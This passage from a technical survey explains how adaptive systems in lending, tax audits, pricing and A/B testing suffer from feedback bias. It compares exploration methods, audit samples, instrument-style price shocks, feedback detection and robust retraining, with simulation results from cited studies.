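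They also describe a possible exception, from work by Duan and colleagues, in which regret and estimation error can both reach their best levels if contexts are diverse enough. A policy that takes different actions in different contexts collects data on all of them without extra exploration. But that work uses a linear model to carry information between contexts, and this step fails when the model is misspecified. In the two-action example, the best policy takes each action half the time without any exploration, and the refitted line is still wrong.

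*Beyond ATE* (Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi, 2025) avoids a linear model and assumes only that average outcomes change smoothly with the context. It proves that accuracy and regret still conflict when the aim is to estimate the difference in average outcome between two actions in every context. In this setting, neither a fixed coin-flip trial nor an algorithm that only minimises regret is optimal. The smoothness assumption rules out the jump in the two-action example but allows a repayment rate that rises steeply over a narrow range of incomes.

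### Confidence intervals from adaptive data

Even with enough exploratory records, standard confidence intervals can fail if earlier outcomes influenced how much the policy explored. *Confidence Intervals for Policy Evaluation in Adaptive Experiments* (Hadad, Hirshberg and colleagues, 2019) shows this with a simple trial of two actions that have the same distribution of outcomes, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The trial assigns the actions by a fair coin for the first half of the cases, then gives 90% of the remaining cases to the action with the higher average so far.

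In a trial of 1,000 cases, each action has about 250 records at the halfway point. If action 1 has an average of −0.1 and loses, it gets about 50 more records, and its final average will be about −0.083. If it has an average of +0.1 and wins, it gets about 450 more, which pull its average down to about +0.036. Later records therefore correct a high early average much more than a low one, so the mean of the final averages over many repetitions is too low. The cause is the same as when a lender underrates a group, although the trial involves no model.

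Inverse propensity weighting removes this bias, but the precision then varies between runs, as in Guo and Xu's example with LinUCB. In the second half of the trial, weighted outcomes have nine times the variance when the action's propensity is 10% instead of 90%, so the usual 95% interval is again unreliable.

Hadad and colleagues correct this by averaging doubly robust scores with a second set of weights that reduce the influence of periods when the action was rare. In the simplest version, each weight is proportional to the square root of the propensity, so every record contributes about the same variance. The method works if the propensity in case t falls no faster than 1/t^α for some α below 1. In simulations with three actions and 100,000 cases, the intervals contained the truth roughly as often as they should, even when the worst action had only about 50 records. The plain average often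 had a smaller error when the actions clearly differed, but its intervals missed the truth far too often when the actions were similar.

Zhang, Janson and Murphy (2020) prove in *Inference for Batched Bandits* that ordinary least squares is unreliable for inference when actions are similar in value. If one action is better, common algorithms such as ε-greedy and Thompson sampling soon choose it at a predictable rate, and the estimated difference is approximately normal. If the actions are equally good, chance determines which one the algorithm chooses more often. The share of data from each action then varies from run to run, however large the batches are and even if every action has a minimum probability of being chosen. As a result, an analyst may report a difference where none exists. For a lender, this risk is greatest with applicants near break-even, for whom lending and refusing have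 nearly the same value.

Their solution suits a lender that updates its policy once a quarter. The probability of choosing each action is fixed within a quarter, so the quarter's data resemble an ordinary randomised trial. The analyst estimates the difference in reward between the two actions separately for each quarter, standardises the results and combines them. The combined estimate is approximately normal whether or not the actions differ. It also remains valid if a recession lowers the reward of both actions equally.

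### A/B tests that share a model

Companies often avoid off-policy evaluation by running an A/B test, which assigns users at random to an old or a new algorithm and compares the results. The comparison is fair only if one group's treatment doesn't affect the other group. Si (2023), in *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests*, points out that this condition fails when both algorithms use a model retrained on both groups' data, because each algorithm's records change the predictions that the other uses.

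Si simulates a video platform that ranks videos by a weighted sum of two predictions, the chance that a user finishes the video and the time the user will spend on it. The test lowers the weight on finishing from 10 to 9, which favours long videos. The prediction models are misspecified because they use the same feature coefficients for short and long videos. Si runs the test 100 times, with 1,280,000 users each time. The table gives the results for viewing time under four ways of training the models. The last column comes from separate tests in which both groups had the same algorithm, so any significant difference was a false alarm.

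| Training during the test | Bias in the estimated effect | Standard deviation across tests | False alarms with identical algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model on everyone's data | −0.059 | 0.009 | 7% |
| No retraining | −0.047 | 0.008 | 6% |
| A separate model for each group | 0.008 | 0.042 | 65% |
| Two models on weighted data | −0.005 | 0.012 | 9% |

With a shared model, the bias is more than six times the standard deviation, so the test would give a precise but wrong estimate of the effect size. Engineers who checked their system by testing an algorithm against itself would not detect this bias, because identical algorithms produce the same kind of data and can't distort each other's training.

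Separate models remove most of the bias, but each is trained on only half the data, and the two drift apart by chance. The standard formula does not account for this drift and gives a standard error of 0.008, about a fifth of the real variation. The weighted method trains a model for each group on all the data, with more weight on records that the group's own algorithm would probably have produced. It has the best balance of bias and variance here, but it raised false alarms in 45% of tests on another measure, the share of short videos.

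Shared training also makes exploration hard to test. Suppose a lender approves some loans at random in one group of branches but not in another, then retrains one model on all the loans. Both groups benefit from the better model, but only the exploring branches bear the losses. Comparing the two groups would therefore show the losses from the random loans and none of the benefit, however useful those loans were.

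### Tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) needs exploration both to find people who owe money and to estimate how much tax goes unpaid in the whole population. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency kept these aims apart. Its National Research Program audited a random sample of about 15,000 returns a year, stratified by income and claimed tax credits. The IRS used this sample to estimate the gap between tax owed and tax paid, which it put at $441 billion, and to train a risk score. It then used the score to select returns for its ordinary audits, but did not train the score on the results of those audits.

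This separation prevents feedback bias because the score is never trained on audits it selected. But the random audits were not designed to raise revenue, and the programme was shrinking, with pressure to cut it further. Henderson and colleagues, some of whom worked at the IRS, tested whether one set of audits could serve both aims.

The researchers used random audits from 2006 to 2014 as a stand-in for the full population. Each year, an algorithm chose 600 of more than 10,000 returns, using 500 facts from each return, and received the results a year later. It also had to estimate the average adjustment, which is the extra tax an audit would find. The researchers ran each algorithm 20 times, starting each run with two years of random audits.

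Their own method, Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted adjustment. It selects groups with higher predictions more often, then picks a return at random from the selected group. This gives each return a known chance of being audited, so the method can estimate the population average by inverse propensity weighting. A setting controls how strongly it favours high predictions. The table includes two versions of the method. "Spread" is the standard deviation of the percentage error across runs.

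| Selection of audits | Source of the population estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Audits finding under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Model's predictions | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| ε-greedy | Model's predictions | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| ε-greedy | Random audits only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive Bin Sampling, higher revenue | Weighted audits | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
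| Adaptive Bin Sampling, lower spread | Weighted audits | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All random | Average of all audits | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Greedy selection raised the most revenue, but only its lead over fully random selection exceeded the margin of error. It used the direct method to estimate unpaid tax, and that estimate had the largest bias. Making a tenth of the audits random reduced the bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. Adaptive Bin Sampling almost eliminated the bias while raising 5% to 7% less revenue than greedy selection, compared with 71% less for fully random audits.

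The unbiased estimates varied much more, however. Combining bias and spread, the model-based estimate under ε-greedy had a typical error of about 10%, compared with 25% to 31% for Adaptive Bin Sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider estimates without a guarantee of unbiasedness unacceptable for many public agencies. Federal guidelines from 2018 called for statistically valid estimates of improper payments with a margin of error of 3% or better, although later guidelines gave agencies more discretion. Larger samples also favour the unbiased methods, because increasing the number of audits from 600 to 15,000 would reduce the spread of estimates from random samples to about a fifth, while a model's bias could remain.

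The experiment probably understates how much exploration helps revenue. The pool of returns was a varied random sample that changed every year, so greedy selection kept encountering new kinds of taxpayers. Henderson and colleagues warn that greedy selection may explore too little in a larger population. They reported that the IRS was incorporating results from this and related research into its audit selection methods.

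### Who bears the cost

These calculations add up losses without accounting for who bears them. In the tax experiment, more than half of the random audits found less than $200, so most of the burden fell on people who had done nothing seriously wrong. Critics of random audits object to this, and an audit that finds nothing may make people less willing to comply in future. Random audits are fairer in one way, since no group escapes scrutiny or attracts it only because of an earlier model's mistakes.

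An exploratory loan costs the lender money and can leave the borrower with a debt they can't repay and a damaged credit record. About two in three of Monedo's random loans went bad. Much of the benefit goes to other people, such as later applicants whom a worse model would have refused. But not exploring also harms people, such as the refused Monedo applicants who would have repaid.

Under selective labels, a lender learns nothing from refusing applicants at random, so only random approvals are worth their cost. Uniform ε-greedy exploration both approves and refuses at random, and at ε = 0.1 it would refuse one in twenty good applicants for no benefit. Similarly, a court would learn nothing about whether defendants appear for trial by jailing some of them at random.

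Random release is informative and favours the defendant, but anyone harmed by a released defendant has not agreed to take part in an experiment. A court could limit random release to defendants close to its usual cut-off, which would reduce the danger but leave its most confident refusals untested. One could also object on principle that defendants with identical records deserve the same decision. Chance already affects bail, though, because a defendant's freedom can depend on which judge hears the case.

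In medicine, patients can consent to randomisation, and the case for it is strongest when doctors don't know which treatment is better. Li, Shi and Simchi-Levi argue that a fixed trial becomes harder to justify as evidence accumulates, because it keeps assigning many patients to a treatment that looks inferior. The problem is worst for rare or fatal diseases. Shifting patients towards the better treatment reduces this harm, but shifting too fast may leave too little data on minorities and rare conditions, which would harm future patients. Li and colleagues prove that the policy their own design recommends after the trial has the smallest achievable loss, however much weight the design gives to participants' welfare.

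They also find that optimal designs tend to spread the loss fairly between groups. But a lender that wants its predictions to be as reliable for a small minority as for a larger group must experiment on a much larger share of the minority. In the earlier calculation, a standard error of 0.045 takes 500 trials of the inferior action, whatever the size of the group. That is 0.5% of a group of 100,000 people and 50% of a group of 1,000.

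People may also resent random treatment they discover by accident. Li and colleagues recall that Amazon varied DVD prices at random in 2000 to measure how demand responded. Customers who found that others had paid less for the same disc accused the company of price discrimination and stopped trusting it. A lender could avoid such a reaction by asking applicants for consent. But applicants who agree may differ from those who decline in ways the lender's records don't show, so loans to volunteers could mislead the lender about everyone else.

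## Other ways to break the loop

Uniform random exploration is expensive because it tries hopeless decisions as often as promising ones. A lender can spend less by changing its decisions only slightly, by making extra loans only to people it almost accepted, or by limiting random decisions to a small audit. It can also put bounds on the missing outcomes instead of collecting them. Most of these methods cost less because they rely on assumptions about the cases the lender doesn't test.

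### Small changes to a price

A seller also gets partial feedback, because it sees demand only at the price it charged. *On the (surprising) sufficiency of linear models for dynamic pricing* (Besbes and Zeevi, 2012) studies a seller that models demand as a straight line although the true demand curve is not straight. In each stage, the seller charges its current price for some periods and a slightly different price for the same number of periods. It then fits a line to that stage's sales, calculates the price that would maximize revenue if the line were correct, and starts the next stage at that price.

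Let λ(p) be average demand at price p, and let r(p) = pλ(p) be revenue. If the two prices are close together, the fitted line has almost the same height and slope as the demand curve at p. The next price is then approximately

p/2 − λ(p)/(2λ′(p)) = p + r′(p)/(2|λ′(p)|).

So the price moves in whichever direction raises revenue and stops only where r′(p) = 0. The line may be badly wrong about distant prices, but those errors don't affect this step.

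For example, if demand at price p is e^(−p/2), revenue is highest at a price of 2. The formula then gives a next price of p/2 + 1, so a seller that starts at 4.5 moves to 3.25, 2.63, 2.31 and 2.16, halving the distance to the best price each time. By contrast, a line fitted to sales at prices spread evenly from 0 to 5 would recommend 2.35 no matter how much data the seller had.

The method assumes that there is one best price and that ½λ|λ″|/(λ′)² is below 1 at every price. Each refit multiplies a small distance from the best price by this factor, so if it were above 1, the price could overshoot further each time. The factor is 0 for a linear demand curve and 1/2 for an exponential one. When sales are noisy, the gap between the two prices must shrink slowly enough for the seller to measure the slope. Besbes and Zeevi use a gap of n^(−1/4) when each price runs for n periods, which is 0.1 for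 10,000 periods. Total regret over T periods is then at most of order (log T)²√T. Even a seller who knew demand was linear could not improve on order √T in general.

They also simulated 500 random demand curves of each of three types, using a version that refits on all past sales. After 1,000 periods, the seller had earned 87% to 95% of the best possible revenue when demand was linear, depending on the noise and the size of the price changes. The range was 89% to 97% for exponential demand and 80% to 96% for demand that followed an S-shaped logit curve.

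A model with only one adjustable number loses this advantage, because it can't match both the height and the slope of the demand curve. Suppose the seller fixes the line's intercept at 1 and fits only its slope. If the price settles, it will be where demand is 1/2, even if another price would bring in more revenue. In one of Besbes and Zeevi's examples, the best price is about 2.6 but the seller settles at 3. In another, the seller starts at the best price, about 3.3, then charges 5.37, 3.44, 5.05 and 3.50, and the price never settles. The seller could easily conclude that the market was changing, even though the demand curve had stayed the same.

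Pooling all past batches stopped the policy from alternating in the two-action example, but here it keeps sales from distant prices in the fit, which pull the line away from the local slope. Besbes and Zeevi simulated the exponential demand curve above with a first price of 4.5. After 10,000 periods of pooled refitting, the most common price was 2.75, which earns about 5% less than the best price of 2. Refitting on recent sales alone removed the influence of the first price but made the estimates more variable.

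### Random price shocks

Comparing two prices becomes harder when demand also depends on a context that keeps changing. Nambiar, Simchi-Levi and Wang (2019), in *Dynamic Learning and Pricing with Model Misspecification*, assume that demand is

b × price + f(x) + noise,

where x describes the product and the season. The seller wrongly assumes that f is linear. Its price depends on x, and so does the error in its model of f, so price and error become correlated. Ordinary least squares then attributes part of that error to the price.

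One solution adds a random shock to each greedy price, +δ or −δ with equal probability. The shock is independent of the context, the greedy price and the noise, so the average of shock × demand is exactly bδ², where b is the price coefficient. The seller can therefore estimate b by regressing demand on the shocks alone. Economists call a variable used this way an instrument. The seller then holds b fixed and fits the rest of the linear model.

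Random shocks do not help if the seller ignores them in the regression. In one simulation where the true value of b was −0.90, the estimate from the shocks averaged −0.91 after 5,000 periods. Ordinary regression on data with the same kind of shocks gave −0.50, the limit of the range the seller had allowed. At x = 0, a seller using that regression would charge 1.50 instead of 1.14. Fitting the ε-greedy data without weights in the two-action example wasted the random trials in a similar way.

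Nambiar and colleagues also ran a simulation based on three years of sales at a department store chain. They built a demand model from the records, treated it as the true demand, and let different algorithms set prices for 35 weeks. Across four groups of products, the shock method earned 7% to 20% more than greedy pricing and 3% to 20% more than ordinary regression with shocks.

The method assumes that a price change has the same effect on demand in every context. If some customers are much more sensitive to price than others, regression on the shocks recovers only an average sensitivity, and the seller will charge some groups too much and others too little. The √T regret guarantee is also relative to the best linear model. If f is far from linear, the seller can meet the guarantee and still earn less in every period than the best prices would bring in.

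### Why distinct actions are harder

Revenue is nearly flat around its peak, so small price changes there cost very little. If demand at price p is e^(−p/2), revenue peaks at a price of 2. Charging 2.1 instead loses about 0.1% of revenue, and charging 2.5 loses about 3%. A seller can keep reducing the cost of each trial by making smaller price changes.

A shop that may charge only $9.99, $19.99 or $29.99 can't keep shrinking its price experiments. It can run them less often, but each one still changes the price by at least $10. For such shops, Nambiar and colleagues' regret bound over T periods rises from order √T to order T^(2/3). Over a million periods, ignoring constants, that raises the bound from 1,000 to 10,000.

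The choice between lending and refusing is even harder, because a lender can't adjust a refusal slightly and see how the result changes. A news site has the same problem when it chooses between an article on politics and one on sport. It can't tell from clicks on the politics article whether the sport article would do better.

But a lender can make small changes to its threshold. In the two-action example, the pooled policy settled at a threshold of 0.419, although action 1 has a payoff of zero below 0.5. If the analyst averaged only the payoffs just above the threshold, instead of fitting a line to all of them, the average would be zero, and the analyst would raise the threshold until it reached 0.5. If the threshold were too high, trials just below it would have payoffs of 1, and the analyst would lower it.

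Such a search would miss anything far from the threshold. Suppose action 1 also gave a reward of 1 for x below 0.2. An analyst who tested only contexts near 0.5 would never discover this and would lose 0.1 per case.

### Bounded exploration and smaller loans

*Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2025) turns the idea of testing near the cut-off into a procedure for lenders. The lender approves everyone who scores above the cut-off, approves people between the cut-off and a lower bound with probability ε, and refuses everyone below the bound. When it updates its estimates, it uses all the loans made below the cut-off but only a random share ε of those made above it. This balances the sample above the lower bound but discards data.

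The procedure assumes that the scores of good and bad borrowers each follow a single-peaked distribution, which the lender knows except for one number, such as the median. Suppose bad borrowers' scores are normally distributed with a median of 7 and a standard deviation of 1, but the lender believes the median is 8. With a cut-off of 9.5, it sets the lower bound at 6.5, so that half the bad borrowers between the two limits would score below 8 if its belief were right. In fact, half of those it observes score below about 7.39, so the lender adopts 7.39 as its new estimate and recalculates both limits.

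Yang and colleagues prove that these estimates converge to the truth under their assumptions, whereas a lender that never explores will overestimate the scores. The lender can set the lower bound higher, which makes exploration safer but slower. In Yang and colleagues' simulations, deeper exploration led to fewer wrong decisions in total, but shallower exploration did better when errors further from the cut-off were given more weight.

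They also tested the procedure on census records, with an income above $50,000 a year standing in for repayment. It corrected most of the initial errors, but one group had only 1,080 high earners, and the estimate for that group was still wrong when the data ran out.

The method relies heavily on the assumption about shape, which lets the lender infer the whole distribution from the part above the bound. If good borrowers form two separate clusters, with one below the bound, the lender never sees the lower cluster. The very low-scoring group that Chien and colleagues' simulated lender wrongly refused could be such a cluster.

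A lender can also limit losses by offering smaller loans to the people it approves for exploration, an option that Yang and colleagues consider. If a borrower defaults on the small loan, the lender knows they are unqualified. But an unqualified borrower repays it with probability γ, and the lender then wrongly records them as qualified. Yang and colleagues prove that, for normal distributions with equal variances, full-sized loans bring the cut-off closer to its best value on average, though small loans can still have the lower total cost.

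Their condition for this covers two periods, with exploration only in the first. Suppose loan prices are the same as before, half of applicants are unqualified, a small loan loses 60 on default, and γ is 0.5. The condition then guarantees that small loans cost less in total if the second period has at most 94% as many applicants as the first. A growing lender gets no such guarantee, because accuracy matters more when it will apply what it learns to more people.

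A higher γ makes the condition easier to meet, since fewer small loans default, but it also makes the results less informative. If γ is 1, every small loan is repaid, and the lender learns nothing about who would repay a large one. A medium-sized loan could therefore be a better experiment, even if it costs more.

### Audit samples

A lender worried about applicants far below its cut-off can approve a small share of all applications at random. It fixes the share in advance, independently of the model's scores, and uses the results to evaluate the model rather than train it.

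*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same safeguard for AI systems in which a model that uses little compute predicts whether a candidate prompt or tool call is worth running on a model that uses more. The system never runs candidates that score below a threshold, so the first model gets no data on its wrong rejections. Randomising among the candidates above the threshold doesn't provide that data. Auditing rejected candidates at a known rate a gives each of them at least that chance of being run, and the system can weight their results by 1/a.

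An audit needs fewer assumptions than the local methods, but its estimates are less precise than those from a weighted log with the same amount of exploration. In the two-action example, suppose the analyst uses the best policy with ε = 0.1 for 10,000 cases and marks the 1,000 in which the action was chosen at random. Those 1,000 cases are an audit sample. The table compares estimates from that sample alone with inverse-propensity-weighted estimates from the whole log. In both, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

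| Standard error of | Random tenth only | All records, weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the best policy | 0.052 | 0.011 |
| Value of the policy with threshold 0.105 | 0.052 | 0.030 |
| Threshold after refitting the lines | 0.043 | 0.031 |

Both columns use the same amount of exploration. The audit is less precise because it leaves out the 9,000 greedy decisions, which contain a lot of information about any policy similar to the current one. In the tax experiment by Henderson and colleagues, estimates from the random tenth of audits also varied more than weighted estimates from all the audits, although the two sets of estimates came from different selection rules.

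In return, the audit is harder to get wrong. With two actions, no record has a weight above 2. The analyst needs to know only one probability, so staff who override ordinary decisions can't distort the estimate unless they also override audited ones. No model trains on the audited cases, so they provide a fair test of any new model, unless the lender tests dozens of models on the same sample and reports the best result, because that result will be partly due to luck.

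Monedo's 1,967 random loans had a default rate of 66%, with a standard error of about one percentage point. If a model would accept the safest fifth of those applicants, the lender has about 390 loans for estimating that model's default rate. If that rate is 24%, the standard error is about two points. An audit of this moderate size can therefore expose a large error in an estimate based on approved loans, but it can't reliably measure a small improvement.

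Like random acceptances, audits yield few records from small groups unless the lender audits them at a higher rate. Audit results also become outdated when the population changes. Wang and colleagues leave open how high the audit rate must be while both the model and its candidates keep changing, and how much the variance of the weights would reduce the savings from running fewer candidates.

### Detecting feedback with added noise

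Random noise can also reveal whether a model's predictions influence its own later inputs. *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors* (Wager, Chamandy and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a search engine that promotes pages it classifies as news. A promoted page gets more clicks, which the classifier treats as a sign of news, so its next prediction for that page is higher.

They add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it, then regress the next period's prediction on that number. The added noise is independent of everything else, so any relationship beyond chance must come from feedback. If feedback is linear, the standard error of its estimated strength is roughly

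(standard deviation of the next prediction) / (standard deviation of the added noise × √n).

With 50,000 predictions, a natural standard deviation of 1 and added noise of 0.1, the standard error is about 0.045. Accounting for today's prediction makes the estimate more precise, because today's prediction usually explains much of tomorrow's.

The researchers tested a version for non-linear feedback on about 100,000 records from a search engine. They added the feedback themselves using about half a dozen rules, so the test shows that the method can recover known feedback, but it doesn't show that the search engine had any. The estimate was close to the true shape of the feedback, even though the rules did not fit the method's assumption that feedback simply adds to the next prediction.

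Wager and colleagues' test checks for changes in the recorded facts about a case, which Pagan and colleagues call a feature loop. It keeps the model fixed, so it does not address feedback bias from retraining. If noise moves one applicant above a lender's cut-off, that applicant's loan enters the training data and slightly changes the next model for everyone. Comparing applicants who received different amounts of noise would largely miss this change because they all share it. Si's A/B tests with a shared model have the same problem.

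### Bounds in place of missing outcomes

A lender that can't or won't make exploratory loans can still account for refused applicants when it retrains its model. Valdrighi and colleagues propose a robust form of retraining in which the lender states a range for each refused applicant's chance of repaying. The model then trains on the recorded outcomes of accepted applicants and on a worst case within that range for the rest.

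Let ℓ₁ be the model's loss on an applicant who repays and ℓ₀ its loss on one who defaults. If the chance of repayment is q, the expected loss is ℓ₀ + q(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀). This is a straight line in q, so its highest value in the range is at l or u. To make training easier, they replace the maximum with a smooth upper bound:

ℓ₀ + log( e^(l(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) + e^(u(ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)) ).

The range for a refused applicant's chance of repaying can always be set at 0% to 100%, but narrower ranges give better models. To narrow them, Valdrighi and colleagues assume that the chance of repaying changes by at most L for each unit of distance between applicants' features. If L is 15 percentage points and an accepted applicant one unit away has a 70% chance of repaying, the refused applicant's chance must be between 55% and 85%. Other accepted applicants, including those from earlier rounds, may narrow the range further.

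For logistic regression, they prove that the parameters after one robust refit differ from those after a refit on complete outcomes by at most

(R/γ) × E[ (u − l) for refused applicants, 0 for accepted ones ],

where R is the largest size of an applicant's feature vector and γ now measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. If the lender refuses half of applicants and their ranges have an average width of 0.1, the expectation is 0.05. Over many refits, the distance from the stable solution under complete outcomes is eventually at most the largest one-step gap divided by 1 − η. Here η is below 1 and measures how strongly people's behaviour responds to the model. If nobody responds, η is zero.

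These bounds concern the model's parameters, and small differences in parameters can still change many decisions. In the paper's counterexample, ordinary retraining sends the parameter θ to its maximum and refuses nine good applicants in ten. With a range of 0 to 1 for refused applicants, robust retraining gives θ ≈ 0.105, provided the maximum is at least that high. This is close to the correct value of 0, but any positive θ still refuses the common type. If the lender knows that at least one in nine of the common type would repay, robust retraining gives exactly θ = 0 and everyone gets a loan.

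Valdrighi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation based on American credit scores, in which loans also changed borrowers' later scores. They retrained a logistic regression 400 times, with 100,000 applicants in each round and a penalty for unequal treatment of black and white applicants. The ranges for refused applicants narrowed to an average width of 0.08. Robust retraining performed almost as well as retraining on complete outcomes, and its parameters ended closer to the stable solution than those of any other method without complete outcomes. Reusing data from earlier rounds without the bounds gave almost the same results as training on accepted applicants alone. A doubly robust estimator diverged, possibly because a strict cut-off yields no outcomes for refused applicants.

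The simulated lender was given the correct value of L and ended 0.212 from the stable solution. A value 50% too high increased that distance to 0.282. A value 50% too low reduced it to 0.159 by narrowing the ranges, but the narrower ranges may exclude the truth, so the guarantee no longer holds.

A lender with a strict cut-off can't learn L from accepted applicants alone, since repayment might change faster among the people it refuses. In an additional experiment, the researchers estimated L from a small set of randomly accepted applicants. So the method can reduce exploration, but the lender still needs either some random loans or a good reason to believe a particular value of L. In the two-action example, no finite L is correct because the payoff jumps at x = 0.5.

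### Lenient and strict decision-makers

Human decision-makers often differ in how much risk they accept, and these differences can supply some of the missing outcomes without a new experiment. Valdrighi and colleagues base their bounds on work by Chen, Li and Mao (2025) about learning from several decision-makers' selectively labelled data.

Suppose a lender assigns applications at random to two loan officers, so that their applicants are comparable. For every 100 applications, the lenient officer grants 90 loans, of which 12 default, and the strict officer grants 70, of which 5 default. If the lenient officer would also approve everyone the strict one approves, the 20 extra loans account for the 7 extra defaults. These loans have a default rate of 35%. With the earlier figures of 100 gained per repaid loan and 600 lost per default, their average return is 0.65 × 100 − 0.35 × 600 = −145.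 The lender learns that the strict officer is right to refuse these applicants as a group.

The contraction method of Lakkaraju and colleagues uses the same kind of data to test a model. To evaluate a model that would approve 70 applicants in 100, the lender takes the lenient officer's 90 loans, removes the 20 that the model rates as riskiest, and counts the defaults among the rest. This test is exact only if the model would also refuse the 10 applicants whom the lenient officer refused, because there are no outcomes for them.

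Both comparisons fail if the officers differ in whom they trust, not just in how many people they approve. One might favour shopkeepers and the other salaried workers. The strict officer would then approve some people whom the lenient one refuses, and the 7 extra defaults would no longer be the defaults of one set of marginal applicants. Assignment may also not be random, for example if a bank sends difficult applications to its most experienced staff. And if even the most lenient officer refuses a certain kind of applicant, comparing officers can't show how those people would repay.

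Replacing the officers with a single model removes the variation that made these comparisons possible. A lender can restore it by randomly assigning each application to one of two cut-offs. Everyone above the lower cut-off then has some chance of a loan, and the lower cut-off approves everyone the higher one does, so the difference in defaults between the two groups describes the applicants who score between the cut-offs. The extra loans to these applicants are again random exploration, and they cost the same as other exploration for a given precision.
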